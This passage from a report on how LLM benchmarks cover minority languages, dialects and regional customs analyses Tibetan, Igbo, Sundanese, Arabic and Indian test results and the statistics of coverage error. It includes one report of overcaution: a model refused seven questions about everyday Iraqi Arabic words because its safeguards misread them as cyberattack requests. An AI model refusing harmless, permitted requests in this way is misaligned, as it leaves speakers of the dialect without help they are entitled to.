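| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Tibetan | 56.5 | 40.9 | 48.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mongolian | 32.5 | 33.3 | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Uyghur | 61.8 | 50.4 | 54.7 |

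On questions asked in Tibetan, Gemini 3 Flash scored 29 points lower on minority knowledge than on general knowledge. Because both sets were in the same language, weak Tibetan alone is unlikely to explain the gap. In a wider comparison of the same kind, Li and colleagues found gaps of 11 to 14 points in each language. They conclude that a translated benchmark can underestimate how hard it is for a model to serve a minority.

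Some of the gap may have other causes. The general questions come from a public Chinese exam collection, which the models may have seen in Chinese during training. An earlier Gemini model drafted the culture and specialised questions from the minority texts, and experts corrected them. Gemini's role in the drafting could make these questions easier for Gemini 3 Flash, and the true gap would then be larger.

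The problem is different for Mongolian, because some models seem to understand too little of the language for the test to reveal much about their knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 33% on both multiple-choice tasks, not far above chance. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 49.1 on open questions about Uyghur culture but 1.7 on those about Mongolian culture. Its translation score was also much lower for Mongolian (4.5) than for Uyghur (30.5), which suggests a language problem. The benchmark uses the traditional Mongolian script of Inner Mongolia, while most writing in the country of Mongolia is in Cyrillic. A model that can read Cyrillic Mongolian could therefore still struggle with the Mongolian written in China.

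The two models that judged the answers to open questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, also took the top two places in all three languages, so they may have favoured their own style. Their scores are still informative, since they had a correlation of 0.77 with those of human experts on a sample of 450 answers. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

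### Igbo: choosing an answer and explaining it

Gemini 3 Flash scored 97% on multiple-choice questions about Mongolian expressions but 15 on open questions about Mongolian culture. The tasks differ in both subject and format, so it is unclear which difference contributes more to the gap. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, avoided this problem by asking the same questions in both formats.

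Igbo has about 30 million speakers in southern Nigeria, but the only part of Nigeria that BLEnD covers is the north, in Hausa. CAB-Igbo, a new benchmark, has 296 questions in English and Igbo on subjects such as kinship, funerals and proverbs. One is about what it means to a family when a kola nut breaks into five parts. Native speakers checked every question, and the team changed or removed any that the speakers could not agree on. The wrong options include Western customs, practices of other ethnic groups and broad generalisations about Africa, so a model's choice can show what kind of mistake it made.

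Eight models took the multiple-choice test. They also wrote short explanations for 59 of the questions, and a linguist who is a native speaker of Igbo rated the explanations. On these questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right option 97.2% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation 26.0% of the time. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 87.0% and 2.3%, and no other model gave fully correct explanations more than 4.5% of the time. Uzor and colleagues call Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini frontier models, but both are old and were built to be fast and cheap, so the results do not show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

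Guessing explains very little of the gap, because a model that scores 97.2% with four options must recognise about 96% of the answers. But some options may give the answer away. According to one proverb, a family shares resources first within the extended family and then within the nuclear one. One wrong option is that people must divide everything into equal individual portions to promote "absolute egalitarianism". A reader who knew nothing about the Igbo could reject such an extreme statement. Researchers could test for such clues by showing models the options without the questions.

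Strict marking also contributed to the gap. The linguist could give 0, 1 or 2 points for cultural accuracy, but the published averages imply that the linguist gave Gemini 2.0 Flash a 1 on only about two of its 177 answers. Half marks were very common in the Indian study. A more lenient rater would probably have found a smaller gap between the formats, but there would still be one, because the linguist judged 93% of the models' English answers to be mainly invented.

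The results show that weak language skill and missing cultural knowledge are separate problems. Llama 3.3 70B chose the right option 99.0% of the time in English but only 46.1% in Igbo, which is a failure of language skill. Its English explanations were usually wrong, so it also lacked cultural knowledge. For six of the eight models, cultural accuracy did not change significantly when the prompts included Igbo, partly because it was already close to zero. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved from an average of 0.24 points out of 2 in English to 0.78 in Igbo. This resembles the masked advantage of local languages, but it appears here without correcting for language skill.

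Poor performance in a language can also hide the third failure. In English, the models' answers often explained an Igbo practice as if it were a Western one. Such answers were rarer in Igbo, but mainly because more of the output was nonsense or repetition. Improving only a model's Igbo might therefore lead to more Western answers, even though the model had not become more biased.

The study also casts doubt on automatic scoring of cultural answers. When Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the other models' explanations, it agreed closely with the linguist on language quality but hardly at all on cultural accuracy, where it gave higher marks. Because there was only one human rater, some of the disagreement may come from the linguist's strictness. The disagreement is still a reason to doubt that the open-question scores for Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur are exact, even though agreement was better on those.

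Uzor and colleagues also criticise BLEnD for asking about the main Thanksgiving dish and Halloween celebrations in Northern Nigeria, where people observe neither holiday. BLEnD includes these questions because it uses the same ones everywhere. They may help to explain why it received more "I don't know" replies about holidays from Northern Nigeria than from anywhere else, about 2.5 per question.

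### Indonesia and West Java

BLEnD covers both Indonesia and West Java, a part of the country with its own language. This is the benchmark's only such comparison, and the two groups' answers were among the most similar of any pair. In each group, four annotators named badminton as the most popular indoor sport and four named Eid al-Fitr as the holiday on which families reunite. Both groups' most common street foods were meatballs and *cilok*, a snack made from tapioca. But Christmas received three votes as a family holiday in Indonesia and one in West Java, and two West Javanese annotators said that schools teach Sundanese.

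If the customs are so similar, Indonesia's score might seem a fair substitute for West Java's. The models' short-answer scores show otherwise. These are averages for the same 15 models as in the Ethiopian comparison:

| Language of the questions | Indonesia | West Java | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian or Sundanese | 70.65% | 38.78% | 31.87 |
| English | 61.64% | 48.24% | 13.40 |

Switching from English to the local language raised Indonesia's score by nine points and lowered West Java's by nine and a half, so more than half of the 32-point gap is linked to the choice of language. A Sundanese speaker may share most of these customs with other Indonesians and still get much worse answers in Sundanese.

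The 13-point gap that remains in English may come partly from the answer keys. The key for Indonesia lists an average of 4.25 different answers per question and the key for West Java 3.10, so a model has more ways to be right about Indonesia on the short-answer test. On the English multiple-choice test, GPT-4 scored 88% for both. The same imbalance affects other places. The eight with annotators from Prolific average 4.0 answers per question, and the eight where the team recruited annotators directly average 3.1, although Assam, which is in the second group, has more than any other place.

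West Java is also an easy case. It is next to Jakarta and is Indonesia's most populous province, so some of the 40 annotators for Indonesia may well have come from there. Answers from Papua or Aceh might be much less similar.

Researchers could help measure the third failure by taking the questions on which the answer keys for Indonesia and West Java differ, and counting how often a model's wrong answer about West Java appears in Indonesia's key. Myung and colleagues report that GPT-4 also made a different kind of mistake. It often answered questions about West Javanese food with *seblak*, a famous dish from the province, whatever the question was. This answer reflects a stereotype of the region rather than the national answer, and the count would show which kind of mistake is more common.

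## Why can a list of languages not cover a dialect continuum?

Basque, Oromo and Sundanese are clearly distinct from the primary languages of their countries, so benchmark builders could include their speakers by adding each language to a list. This is much harder when neighbouring forms of speech differ only slightly. Linguists call any distinct form of speech a language variety, whether people regard it as a language or a dialect. A dialect continuum is a chain of varieties in which speakers of neighbouring varieties understand each other but speakers from distant parts of the chain may not.

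### A chain of villages

In *Dialectology*, Chambers and Trudgill imagine a journey through villages A to Z. People from A understand those from B very well and those from F quite well, but they struggle to understand those from M and cannot understand those from Z at all. Yet people from neighbouring villages always understand each other.

Suppose for simplicity that 26 villages, A to Z, are evenly spaced along a line and people understand anyone up to ten villages away. A and K understand each other, and so do K and L, but A and L do not, so mutual understanding cannot sort the villages into separate languages. If all speakers of a language must understand each other, the chain needs at least three languages, such as A–K, L–V and W–Z. That puts the neighbours K and L in different languages, and A–D, E–O and P–Z would work just as well. If only neighbouring villages need to understand each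 other, all 26 share one language, even though people in A and Z cannot talk to each other.

Rural dialects form a chain like this from the coast of Portugal to Belgium and southern Italy. Another connects Vienna with Ostend on the Belgian coast. Understanding is a matter of degree and can be unequal. Danes reportedly understand Norwegians better than Norwegians understand Danes. Chambers and Trudgill also describe a study in Africa in which a powerful group that wanted to absorb its neighbours' territory said it understood their language, while the neighbours said they could not understand the powerful group.

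A continuum can also run between social classes. In Jamaica, it stretches from standard English to the varieties of Creole furthest from English. Most people move along part of it depending on the situation, so even a single speaker may not belong at one point.

### Who draws the borders?

The borders between languages on a continuum usually come from states and their standard varieties, the codified forms used in schools, government and most writing. What is now southern Sweden belonged to Denmark until 1658, and people considered its dialects Danish. Within about 40 years of the Swedish conquest, people considered the same dialects Swedish. Chambers and Trudgill explain that the dialects had not changed, but their speakers now looked to standard Swedish instead of standard Danish.

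Official lists of languages contain many such decisions. In India's 2011 census, people gave more than 19,500 names for their mother tongues. Officials reduced these to 1,369 and grouped the larger ones into 121 languages. The total for Hindi, 528 million, covers more than 50 mother tongues, including Bhojpuri (51 million people), Rajasthani (26 million) and Chhattisgarhi (16 million). Only about 322 million people named Hindi itself. If a benchmark tested India in Hindi and claimed to cover all 528 million people, nearly two in five of them would be people who named another mother tongue. Officials also used to count Maithili under Hindi, but listed it separately after India added it to the constitution's list of languages in 2003.

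ISO 639-3, an international standard that assigns three-letter codes to languages, gives Bhojpuri its own code, while another official list counts Bhojpuri speakers as Hindi speakers. The standard also has codes for macrolanguages, which are groups of related varieties that people treat as one language for some purposes. The Arabic macrolanguage covers nearly 30 varieties, so a dataset labelled "Arabic" could contain any of them. The Chinese macrolanguage covers more than a dozen, including Mandarin, Cantonese and Wu.

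These codes affect which varieties researchers can study. In *Versteasch du mi?*, Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi (2026) point out that without a code, it is nearly impossible to track how well a variety is represented in language models. One example is the German dialect of South Tyrol in northern Italy, which about 300,000 people use in daily life. Researchers usually treat it as part of a broader category and rarely test it separately. Adding a country to the language code, as in "French, Canada", does not distinguish regions within that country.

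### Finer labels for Arabic

Modern Standard Arabic is the language of newspapers, schools and official documents across the Arab world, but people mostly speak regional dialects. Researchers group these dialects by region (five or six), by country (more than 20) or by city and province (over 100). Smaller units give more precise labels, but the labels still overlap.

Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy (2025), in *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP*, used 978 social media posts in dialect to measure how much Arabic dialects overlap. Three people from each of 11 countries judged whether someone from their country could have written each post. By majority vote, 56% of the posts were valid in more than one of five regions, and 12% were valid in all five. If a benchmark labels such a post "Egyptian", a correct answer may show that a model understands Arabic used in several countries,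 but not that it can handle the distinctive features of Egyptian Arabic.

A country can also be too large a unit for classifying dialects. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (Altakrori, Habash and colleagues, 2025) matches the city labels of an existing dialect-identification program to the five national dialects in its study. It groups Baghdad with Saudi Arabia, Mosul with Syria, and Basra with the United Arab Emirates. By this grouping, "Iraqi Arabic" covers three cities whose speech belongs with that of three other countries.

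### What happens to scores away from the standard?

In 2024, Faisal, Ahia and colleagues (2024), in *DIALECTBENCH*, combined existing datasets into a collection of 281 varieties and ten tasks, such as translation and judging whether a text is positive or negative. They grouped the varieties into 40 clusters and measured the gap between each variety and its cluster's standard:

gap = (score on standard − score on variety) ÷ score on standard

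A model that scores 80 on the standard and 60 on a dialect has a gap of 25%, because the gap is calculated relative to the standard score. Swiss German had a large gap on some tasks, and translation worked better for the dialects of northern Switzerland, which is closer to Germany. Among Arabic cities, translation scores were highest for Riyadh and lowest for Sfax in Tunisia. Because human translations were scarce, these scores measure how closely the English translation of each dialect sentence matches a machine translation of its standard equivalent. A mistake that appears in both translations therefore doesn't lower the score.

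DialectBench covers the 281 varieties for which data had already been published, and they are not evenly spread along any continuum. Some labels refer to a country, others to a city or to text from Twitter. None of its ten tasks tests knowledge of customs. The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest because the models it tested, including mBERT and Mistral 7B, are far behind current ones.

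When a model scores lower on a real dialect than on the standard language, the cause is hard to identify, because dialects differ from the standard in several ways at once and the model may have seen some of them in training. *Evaluating Large Language Models along Dimensions of Language Variation* (Bafna, Murray and Yarowsky, 2024) avoids these problems by creating artificial varieties at controlled distances from seven standard languages.

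Their program can respell sounds, alter word endings and change whole words. The researchers set a probability for each kind of change. At 0.3, for example, each common word ending has a 30% chance of changing. The program applies each chosen change throughout the text, much as real sound changes tend to affect many words in the same way. It respells small grammatical words and replaces nouns, verbs and other content words with invented words that look plausible in the language. In one German sentence about a satellite, *von* ("by") became *vän* and *befördert* ("transported") became *veraumoden*. The model's output still correctly described a rocket sending the satellite into orbit.

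The researchers then measured how much of the model's performance above chance it lost:

loss = (score on standard − score on altered text) ÷ (score on standard − score from guessing)

Suppose a model's score on two-option questions falls from 80% to 65%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model has lost half its performance above chance. Under the DialectBench formula, which ignores guessing, the gap would be only 19%.

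Bafna and colleagues tested BLOOMZ, a small multilingual model, on translation into English, story completion and judging whether one sentence follows from another. On average, the model's performance fell roughly in proportion to how much a program had altered the text. Replacing content words lowered performance more than respelling grammatical words did. Even when the program altered all the common word endings, the model lost only 50–70% of its performance above chance, probably because it could still recognise the stems.

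The method can also place a real variety on the same scale. If 40 of 100 grammatical words differ between Hindi and a related variety, the estimated probability for that kind of change is 0.4, and the drop in score for artificial varieties at 0.4 predicts the drop for the real one. The researchers tried this on 19 real languages and dialects, including Bhojpuri, Swedish and eight varieties of Arabic. Scores generally fell with distance, but often by less than predicted. Some of these varieties may have been in the model's training data, or the model may have learned some of the words from another language. It translated Galician better than Spanish, which may mean that the test material had leaked into its training data.

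In a closer look at Awadhi, which India's census counts as a mother tongue under Hindi, the model translated 27 of 70 sentences correctly and another 17 partly. These results come from one old model, and the artificial varieties do not change word order or give existing words new meanings. *Trans-EnV* (2025) covers grammar by describing each variety of English with 235 features. It also found larger drops in performance for varieties further from standard American English on two tests, one of science questions and one of working out what a pronoun refers to.

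Part of the cause may be that models split words into fragments based on how often those fragments appeared in a sample of text. A dialect word with an unfamiliar spelling may break into five or six fragments that mean little on their own. Platzgummer and colleagues note that the extra fragments can also make a dialect more expensive to use, because many companies charge by the fragment.

For Arabic, Altakrori and colleagues had professional translators put 3,135 exam questions into standard Arabic and five dialects. They tested 19 open-weight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and measured how much vocabulary each dialect version shared with the standard one:

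| Variety | Vocabulary shared with standard Arabic | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic | 100% | 51.9% |
| Saudi | 70% | 48.2% |
| Emirati | 61% | 49.8% |
| Egyptian | 59% | 48.9% |
| Syrian | 51% | 46.6% |
| Moroccan | 41% | 45.0% |

Accuracy is lowest for the two dialects with the least shared vocabulary, but the Saudi dialect does not fit the pattern. The models are small, so the table shows a tendency rather than what a user of a leading model would experience in 2026.

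### Understanding a dialect and knowing its speakers' customs

The exam questions in that study cover subjects such as algebra, nutrition and United States history, so they test whether a model understands Moroccan Arabic but not whether it knows anything about Morocco. The artificial varieties separate language from cultural knowledge even more completely, because they have no speakers and therefore no customs.

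Linguistic distance is also a poor guide to cultural distance. Serbs and Croats understand each other easily, but most Serbs celebrate Christmas on 7 January and most Croats on 25 December. In BLEnD, people in West Java gave much the same answers as other Indonesians, although Sundanese and Indonesian are different languages. South Tyroleans share a dialect group with most of Austria but live under Italian law. A model could therefore handle differences in language well and differences in culture badly, or the reverse.

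A benchmark can separate them by asking about the same customs in both a dialect and the standard. Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*, did this for 13 countries with 3,471 short conversations about daily life. Native speakers revised each conversation in standard Arabic and then translated it into their country's dialect. The model has to choose the culturally appropriate reply from three options. About 40% of the conversations concern customs specific to one country. The table compares GPT-5 with Hala-9B, the small model that did best in dialect:

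| Model and type of custom | Standard Arabic | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, specific to one country | 90.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5, not specific to one country | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Hala-9B, specific to one country | 71.1% | 66.0% |
| Hala-9B, not specific to one country | 82.6% | 78.2% |

Switching from standard Arabic to dialect did not lower GPT-5's accuracy overall, but it lowered Hala-9B's by four to five points. Questions about country-specific customs lowered accuracy more, by four to six points for GPT-5 and about 12 for Hala-9B. Those questions may be harder for other reasons, but the comparison between standard Arabic and dialect uses the same questions in both. Nine of the ten small models did worse in dialect, by one to seven points, and the tenth was close to chance in both.

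Al Kautsar and colleagues acknowledge that some dialect versions still resemble the standard Arabic they came from. The gap between standard and dialect might therefore be larger in natural conversation.

In one of the two Arabic studies, naming the country and region in the prompt raised Hala-9B's accuracy on dialect questions about customs by three points. In the other, naming the dialect in the exam questions lowered average accuracy by about two points. A place name may help a model recall a custom without helping it understand a sentence.

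Writing in a dialect is a separate skill. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to continue a conversation in a particular country's Arabic dialect, an identification program assigned its reply to the right dialect only 45% of the time. That figure probably understates GPT-5's ability, because the program gives each reply one label, although many Arabic sentences are valid in several dialects, and because it recognised only 72% of GPT-5's standard Arabic replies as standard.

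### Iraq in standard Arabic

*Mizan* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026), a new Iraqi benchmark, gives some idea of what a country-level benchmark would miss if it tested Iraq only in standard Arabic. The researchers wrote 340 questions and tasks and tested 27 models on the 190 that software could score. Forty of these are in standard Arabic, and nine models got them all right. Most models scored 14–18 points lower on the Iraqi part, a difference the researchers describe as a dialect gap.

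The arithmetic suggests another explanation, at least for the strongest models. The Iraqi score is an average of three tasks: understanding everyday Iraqi Arabic, answering questions about Iraq, and extracting details such as the sender and reference number from official letters. The standard Arabic part has no letters. GPT-6 Astra scored 84.4 on the Iraqi part as a whole and 53.7 on the letters, so its average on the other two tasks was

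(3 × 84.4 − 53.7) ÷ 2 ≈ 99.8

GPT-6 Astra therefore made almost no mistakes with the dialect or the facts, and nearly all of its gap comes from the letters. The letters depend more on administrative conventions, such as which office counts as the sender, than on everyday speech.

Claude Fable 5 refused seven questions about ordinary Iraqi Arabic words, including *hassa* ("now") and *khosh* ("good"), because its safeguards classified the questions as requests about cyberattacks. It refused none of the standard Arabic questions, so a test in standard Arabic alone could not have revealed the refusals.

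A test in Iraqi Arabic would still poorly represent someone from Mosul who asks in her own dialect what to bring to a funeral. Alseelawi and Aljumaily have no questions in the Mosul variety because they have not yet found anyone from there to write them. They also removed words known only in some regions, which moves the test towards the most widely shared form of Iraqi Arabic. Their questions about Iraq cover history, geography, institutions and popular culture, so even a perfect score is little evidence that a model knows funeral customs. A test in standard Arabic that asked only about "Iraq" could miss both her dialect and her local customs.

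### Choosing what to test

No benchmark can include every village, so builders have to choose which parts of a continuum to sample. One approach is to test a few places at known distances apart. Suppose the standard variety is based on village M, and a model scores 56 in the speech of village A, 80 in M's and 54 in Z's. If its score falls steadily with distance from M, it should score about 66 in the speech of F, which builders could check with a small test there. The results then support a claim about the three places and a cautious estimate for those in between. Estimating knowledge of customs this way would be risky, because funeral practices can change abruptly at a religious border between two villages even where the dialect does not.

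Uzor and colleagues' Igbo benchmark includes two points on the dialect continuum. Some prompts ask the model to answer as a person from Imo, whose speech is the reference for standard Igbo, and others as a person from Ebonyi, whose dialect is much rarer in digital text. Comparing the results can show a difference between these two places, but not how far beyond each place its result holds.

Builders can also group texts by their distance from the standard language, wherever the writers live. For Arabic, Keleg and colleagues use a score from 0 for standard Arabic to 1 for highly dialectal text. Sentences with higher scores tend to fit fewer countries' dialects, and this correlation (−0.52) is stronger than the one for sentence length (−0.28). A benchmark that reported accuracy for low, medium and high dialect scores could show whether a model does worse on strongly dialectal Arabic, but not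 how well it does for Moroccans or Syrians in particular.

The boundaries between such bands depend on who rates the texts, since speakers of different dialects can score the same sentence very differently. They also depend on what the texts are about. In the exam questions that Altakrori and colleagues used, Saudi was the closest dialect to standard Arabic and Moroccan the furthest. An earlier study of travel phrases had found Saudi much further away and Moroccan relatively close.

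A third option is to record what contributors call their own speech and where they grew up. Researchers can then report results for people who say they speak Bhojpuri, and regroup the data later if they disagree with the original categories. The labels will still reflect politics and prestige, and some people who speak Bhojpuri at home may answer "Hindi". Some recent Arabic studies are careful about how they interpret labels. *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* (2026) treats dialect labels as dataset annotations rather than fixed identities. *GigaSpeech 3* (2026), a speech-recognition study, uses five country labels but warns that speech varies widely by region and social group within each country.

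Anyone who builds a written test must decide how to spell varieties that have no official spelling. Alseelawi and Aljumaily made their own rules for Iraqi Arabic and applied them throughout, while Altakrori and colleagues let translators keep natural variations. In the conversations from 13 countries, the dialect versions have slightly fewer words in total than the standard ones but 40% more distinct words, perhaps partly because people spell the same word in different ways.

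Uniform spelling makes scores easier to compare, but they then apply only to text spelled that way. A user who spells differently might get worse answers. Benchmark builders could measure this by asking the same question in several spellings that speakers use and reporting how much the score changes. For short-answer questions, they would also need to accept each of those spellings as correct, or a model could lose points for a spelling that many speakers use.

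## How wrong can a country score be, and what does wider coverage cost?

A country score leaves some people out, however builders choose what to test. The error depends on how many people are left out and how much better or worse the model performs for them than for the people included.

### Coverage error

Suppose a country's population consists of several groups, and S<sub>g</sub> is the score a model would get on questions about group g's customs, asked in that group's language. If w<sub>g</sub> is the group's share of the population, the national score is the population-weighted mean:

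S(national) = w<sub>1</sub>S<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>S<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>k</sub>S<sub>k</sub>

If a benchmark covers only one group, everyone else can count as a second group that makes up a share u of the population:

S(national) = (1 − u) × S(tested) + u × S(untested)

A table that gives S(tested) as the country's score is wrong by the difference between the two scores, which is the coverage error:

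coverage error = S(tested) − S(national) = u × [S(tested) − S(untested)]

Survey statisticians use the same formula for telephone polls that miss households without a phone. The error is zero only if the benchmark leaves nobody out or the model does equally well for the people it covers and the people it omits. The error is more likely to be positive than negative, because benchmark builders tend to choose the language with the most text.

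As a hypothetical example, take a benchmark that covers 44% of a country's people, about the share of Indians whom the 2011 census counted as Hindi speakers. A model scores 80% on it. If the model would score 65% for everyone else, the national score is

0.44 × 80 + 0.56 × 65 = 71.6%

and the coverage error is 8.4 points. But the builders do not know the 65% unless someone tests the other groups. With no information about them, their score could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the national score could be anywhere from 35% to 91%. The width of this range, 56 points, is simply the percentage of people left out.

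More questions in Hindi would not narrow the range. They would help establish whether the model scores 80% or 78% for Hindi speakers, but not how it scores for the other 56% of the population.

Assumptions can narrow the range. On a test with four options, a model should score about 25% on the untested groups by guessing alone, which raises the lower limit from 35% to 49%. Gaps measured in other studies can narrow the range further. Regions in the INDICA study differed by at most five points, while models in the BLEnD study scored 32 points lower on West Java in Sundanese than on Indonesia in Indonesian. With 56% of people left out, a five-point gap would produce a coverage error of 2.8 points and a 32-point gap an error of 18, putting the national score between 62% and 77%. This range is more useful, but it assumes that the gaps in India are similar to those in other studies, some of which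 tested much older models.

A small coverage error can hide a serious problem for the people left out. If a model answers correctly 80% of the time for the 95% of the population that a benchmark covers, but 48% of the time for the other 5%, the national score is only 1.6 points too high.

### Who counts, and for how much?

The share left out depends on who counts as covered. Only about 27% of Indians named Hindi itself as their mother tongue, and if the benchmark represents only them, the range widens to 21–95%. Bilingual people complicate the calculation further, because a Marathi speaker who writes to a chatbot in Hindi may get the fluency the Hindi test measured even though the test didn't cover her customs.

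Weighting by population is also a choice, and it lets large groups dominate because it treats every person equally. Suppose a model scores 80% for a majority of 95% and 40% for a minority of 5%. The population-weighted score is 78%, but weighting the two groups equally gives 60%. A company might prefer to weight groups by their share of its users, which would favour people who already find its product useful. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, the lowest group score may matter more than any average.

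Benchmark builders also weight topics, often without discussing it. Legal norms count for more than any other category in the cultural half of XL-SafetyBench. Choi and colleagues found that models recognised 56% of breaches of legal norms and 32% of those involving symbolic taboos and gifts. The weights hardly matter here, since counting all six categories equally would change the overall average from 49.9% to 49.4%.

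### Sampling error and repeated questions

Even for the group it covers, a benchmark uses only a sample of the questions it could have asked. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points with 20 questions, 8 with 100 and 2.5 with 1,000. This margin accounts only for the choice of questions. A different panel of annotators might also have produced different gold answers.

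Sampling error shrinks as the number of questions grows, but coverage error does not. Suppose the builders ask 1,000 questions in the hypothetical country, all in Hindi. Their score would typically differ from the national score by about 8.5 points, counting both kinds of error, and almost all of that would be coverage error. If they instead asked 50 questions about Hindi speakers' customs and 50 drawn from all the other groups, then weighted the results by population, the typical error would fall to about 4.5 points with a tenth as many questions. But the second set would be harder to produce, because the other groups speak dozens of languages.

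The formula for the margin also assumes that each question is a fresh test. XL-SafetyBench's 100 scenarios per country come from 20 norms, with five scenarios for each. A model that does not know the Turkish taboo on throwing away bread will probably fail all five scenarios about it. The effective number of scenarios is therefore less than 100:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

In this formula, m is the number of scenarios per norm, and ρ measures how similar a model's results are across the scenarios for the same norm. If ρ is 0, the five results are unrelated, and if it is 1, the model always passes or fails all five together.

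| ρ | Effective number of scenarios | Margin at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | ±8 points |
| 0.25 | 50 | ±11 |
| 0.5 | 33 | ±14 |
| 1 | 20 | ±18 |

The true value of ρ is probably between the extremes. Models recognised far more breaches in short queries than in long scenarios, so a model that knows a norm may still fail some of the five scenarios about it. Anyone with the results for each scenario could estimate ρ.

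Choi and colleagues consider 100 scenarios enough to compare countries, but note that they provide limited statistical power for individual norms or categories. Whether 100 is enough to compare countries depends on ρ and on the size of the gap. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 recognised 85% of the breaches for the United States and 63% for India. The margin on this 22-point gap is 12 points if all the scenarios are independent, 20 if ρ is 0.5 and 26 if ρ is 1. The gap is therefore well outside the margin in the first case, just outside it in the second and within it in the third. Comparisons of two models on one country are more reliable, since both models are tested on the same scenarios.

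A team limited to 100 scenarios would therefore learn more about a country from 100 norms with one scenario each than from 20 norms with five each. Several scenarios per norm are still useful for testing whether a model applies each norm consistently.

### Adding languages, regions and estimates

Testing the same questions in more languages helps explain a low score. Choi and colleagues also tested models in English on the questions for seven countries. Average scores were almost identical in English and the local languages, at about 47.5%. But models scored 0.9 to 6.3 points higher in the local language for Spain, France and Germany, and 1.3 to 4.2 points higher in English for Türkiye, South Korea, India and Japan.

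An English version takes relatively little work to produce. Testing ten countries in all ten of their languages would require 100 versions, and many, such as questions about Spain in Japanese, would be of little use. Adding countries that share a language makes more sense, and Choi and colleagues plan to do this with Spain, Mexico and Argentina.

Such a comparison could be revealing for Bengali, which people speak in both India and Bangladesh. *Samiksha* (Bhat, Hamna and colleagues) evaluated chatbots in 11 Indian languages. When an Indian asked in Bengali about paying an electricity bill online, the reply recommended payment services used in Bangladesh. Another reply applied Bangladeshi labour law. The prompts did not name a country, and the models might have answered correctly if the prompts had specified India. Asking the same question with each country named would help to settle this.

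Translating questions does not reduce coverage error, however. An English version of a Hindi benchmark still asks about the customs that its Hindi-speaking contributors chose. Covering more people requires questions and answers from other groups, and builders must decide how many to collect from each. Suppose they can afford 400 independent questions for a country with three regions, and a model's accuracy is 80% in all of them:

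| Region's share of population | Margin if questions are proportional to population | Margin if each region has the same number |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | ±5 points (280 questions) | ±7 (133) |
| 25% | ±8 (100) | ±7 (133) |
| 5% | ±18 (20) | ±7 (133) |
| Whole country | ±4 | ±5 |

Equal numbers make the national score slightly less precise but give a much better estimate for the smallest region. The builders must still weight the regions by population when they calculate a national score, or the smallest region would count for a third of it.

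When some groups have very few questions, researchers can pool information across groups. They move each group's score towards the overall average, and move it further when the group's own score is less certain:

pooled score = λ × (group's own score) + (1 − λ) × (average of all groups)

λ = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true scores, and s is the standard error of the group's own score. Suppose a model answers 50% of 25 questions correctly for one group, while the average across all groups is 80%. Then s is 10 points. If τ is also 10 points, λ is one half and the pooled score is 65%.

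Pooling reduces the typical error across many groups, but it can hide an exceptionally bad result for one of them. The 50% might be accurate, and a group that a model serves unusually badly is the one a developer most needs to find. If a group has no questions and the researchers have no other evidence, such as how much text exists in the group's language, pooling assigns it the average. This repeats the assumption that caused the coverage error.

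### Experts and communities as question writers

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (November 2025) presented a benchmark that covers India much more widely than a test in Hindi. It has 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The 261 experts who wrote and reviewed the questions include a Telugu screenwriter, an editor of Kannada dictionaries and a chess grandmaster. For each question, they supplied an ideal answer and weighted criteria that a model uses to grade responses.

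By the 2011 census categories, IndQA's languages are the mother tongues of about 88% of Indians. On any 0-to-100 scale, this narrows the range of possible country scores left by untested languages from 56 points to 12. The largest missing language is Urdu, with about 51 million speakers. The 88% also includes people such as Bhojpuri speakers, whom the census counts under Hindi.

Each language has about 190 questions on average, but each combination of language and subject, such as food in Odia, has only about 19. OpenAI warns against using the scores to compare languages, because the questions differ between languages.

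The selection of questions also limits what a score means. OpenAI tested each question on its strongest models at the time and kept only those that most of the models failed. This leaves room to measure progress, but a score of 40% does not mean that a model gives Indian users wrong answers 60% of the time. The selection could also put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage against competitors. Some of the failures were probably due to chance, so the same models might do slightly better on a second attempt.

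While IndQA's experts wrote difficult questions about their specialities, *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) started with the questions that ordinary people might ask. Microsoft Research India ran this pilot study of health chatbots with Karya, which provides paid digital work in India, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in AI.

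The team first interviewed five civil-society organisations about the questions people ask and what makes a good answer, and used the interviews to choose eight topics, such as maternal health and care for older people. Fifteen workers then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. One worker had heard that papaya leaves help with dengue and asked if it was true. Another asked what to do when older women at home say to breastfeed immediately after birth but hospital doctors prevent it. A test based on textbooks might cover dengue and breastfeeding but miss the disagreement between the older women and the doctors.

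The questions were open-ended and the answers depended on a person's circumstances, so the team did not write gold answers. Native speakers instead rated the responses for qualities such as clarity and usefulness. The organisations disagreed about what makes a good answer. One favoured a reassuring reply that might be slightly optimistic, while another wanted complete facts with references.

Legal advice raises the same problem. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, a woman whose husband sometimes hits her asks how to stay safe without sending him to jail. The chatbot correctly cites the law on domestic violence but does not address her dilemma. A test that checked only for the right law would mark the answer correct.

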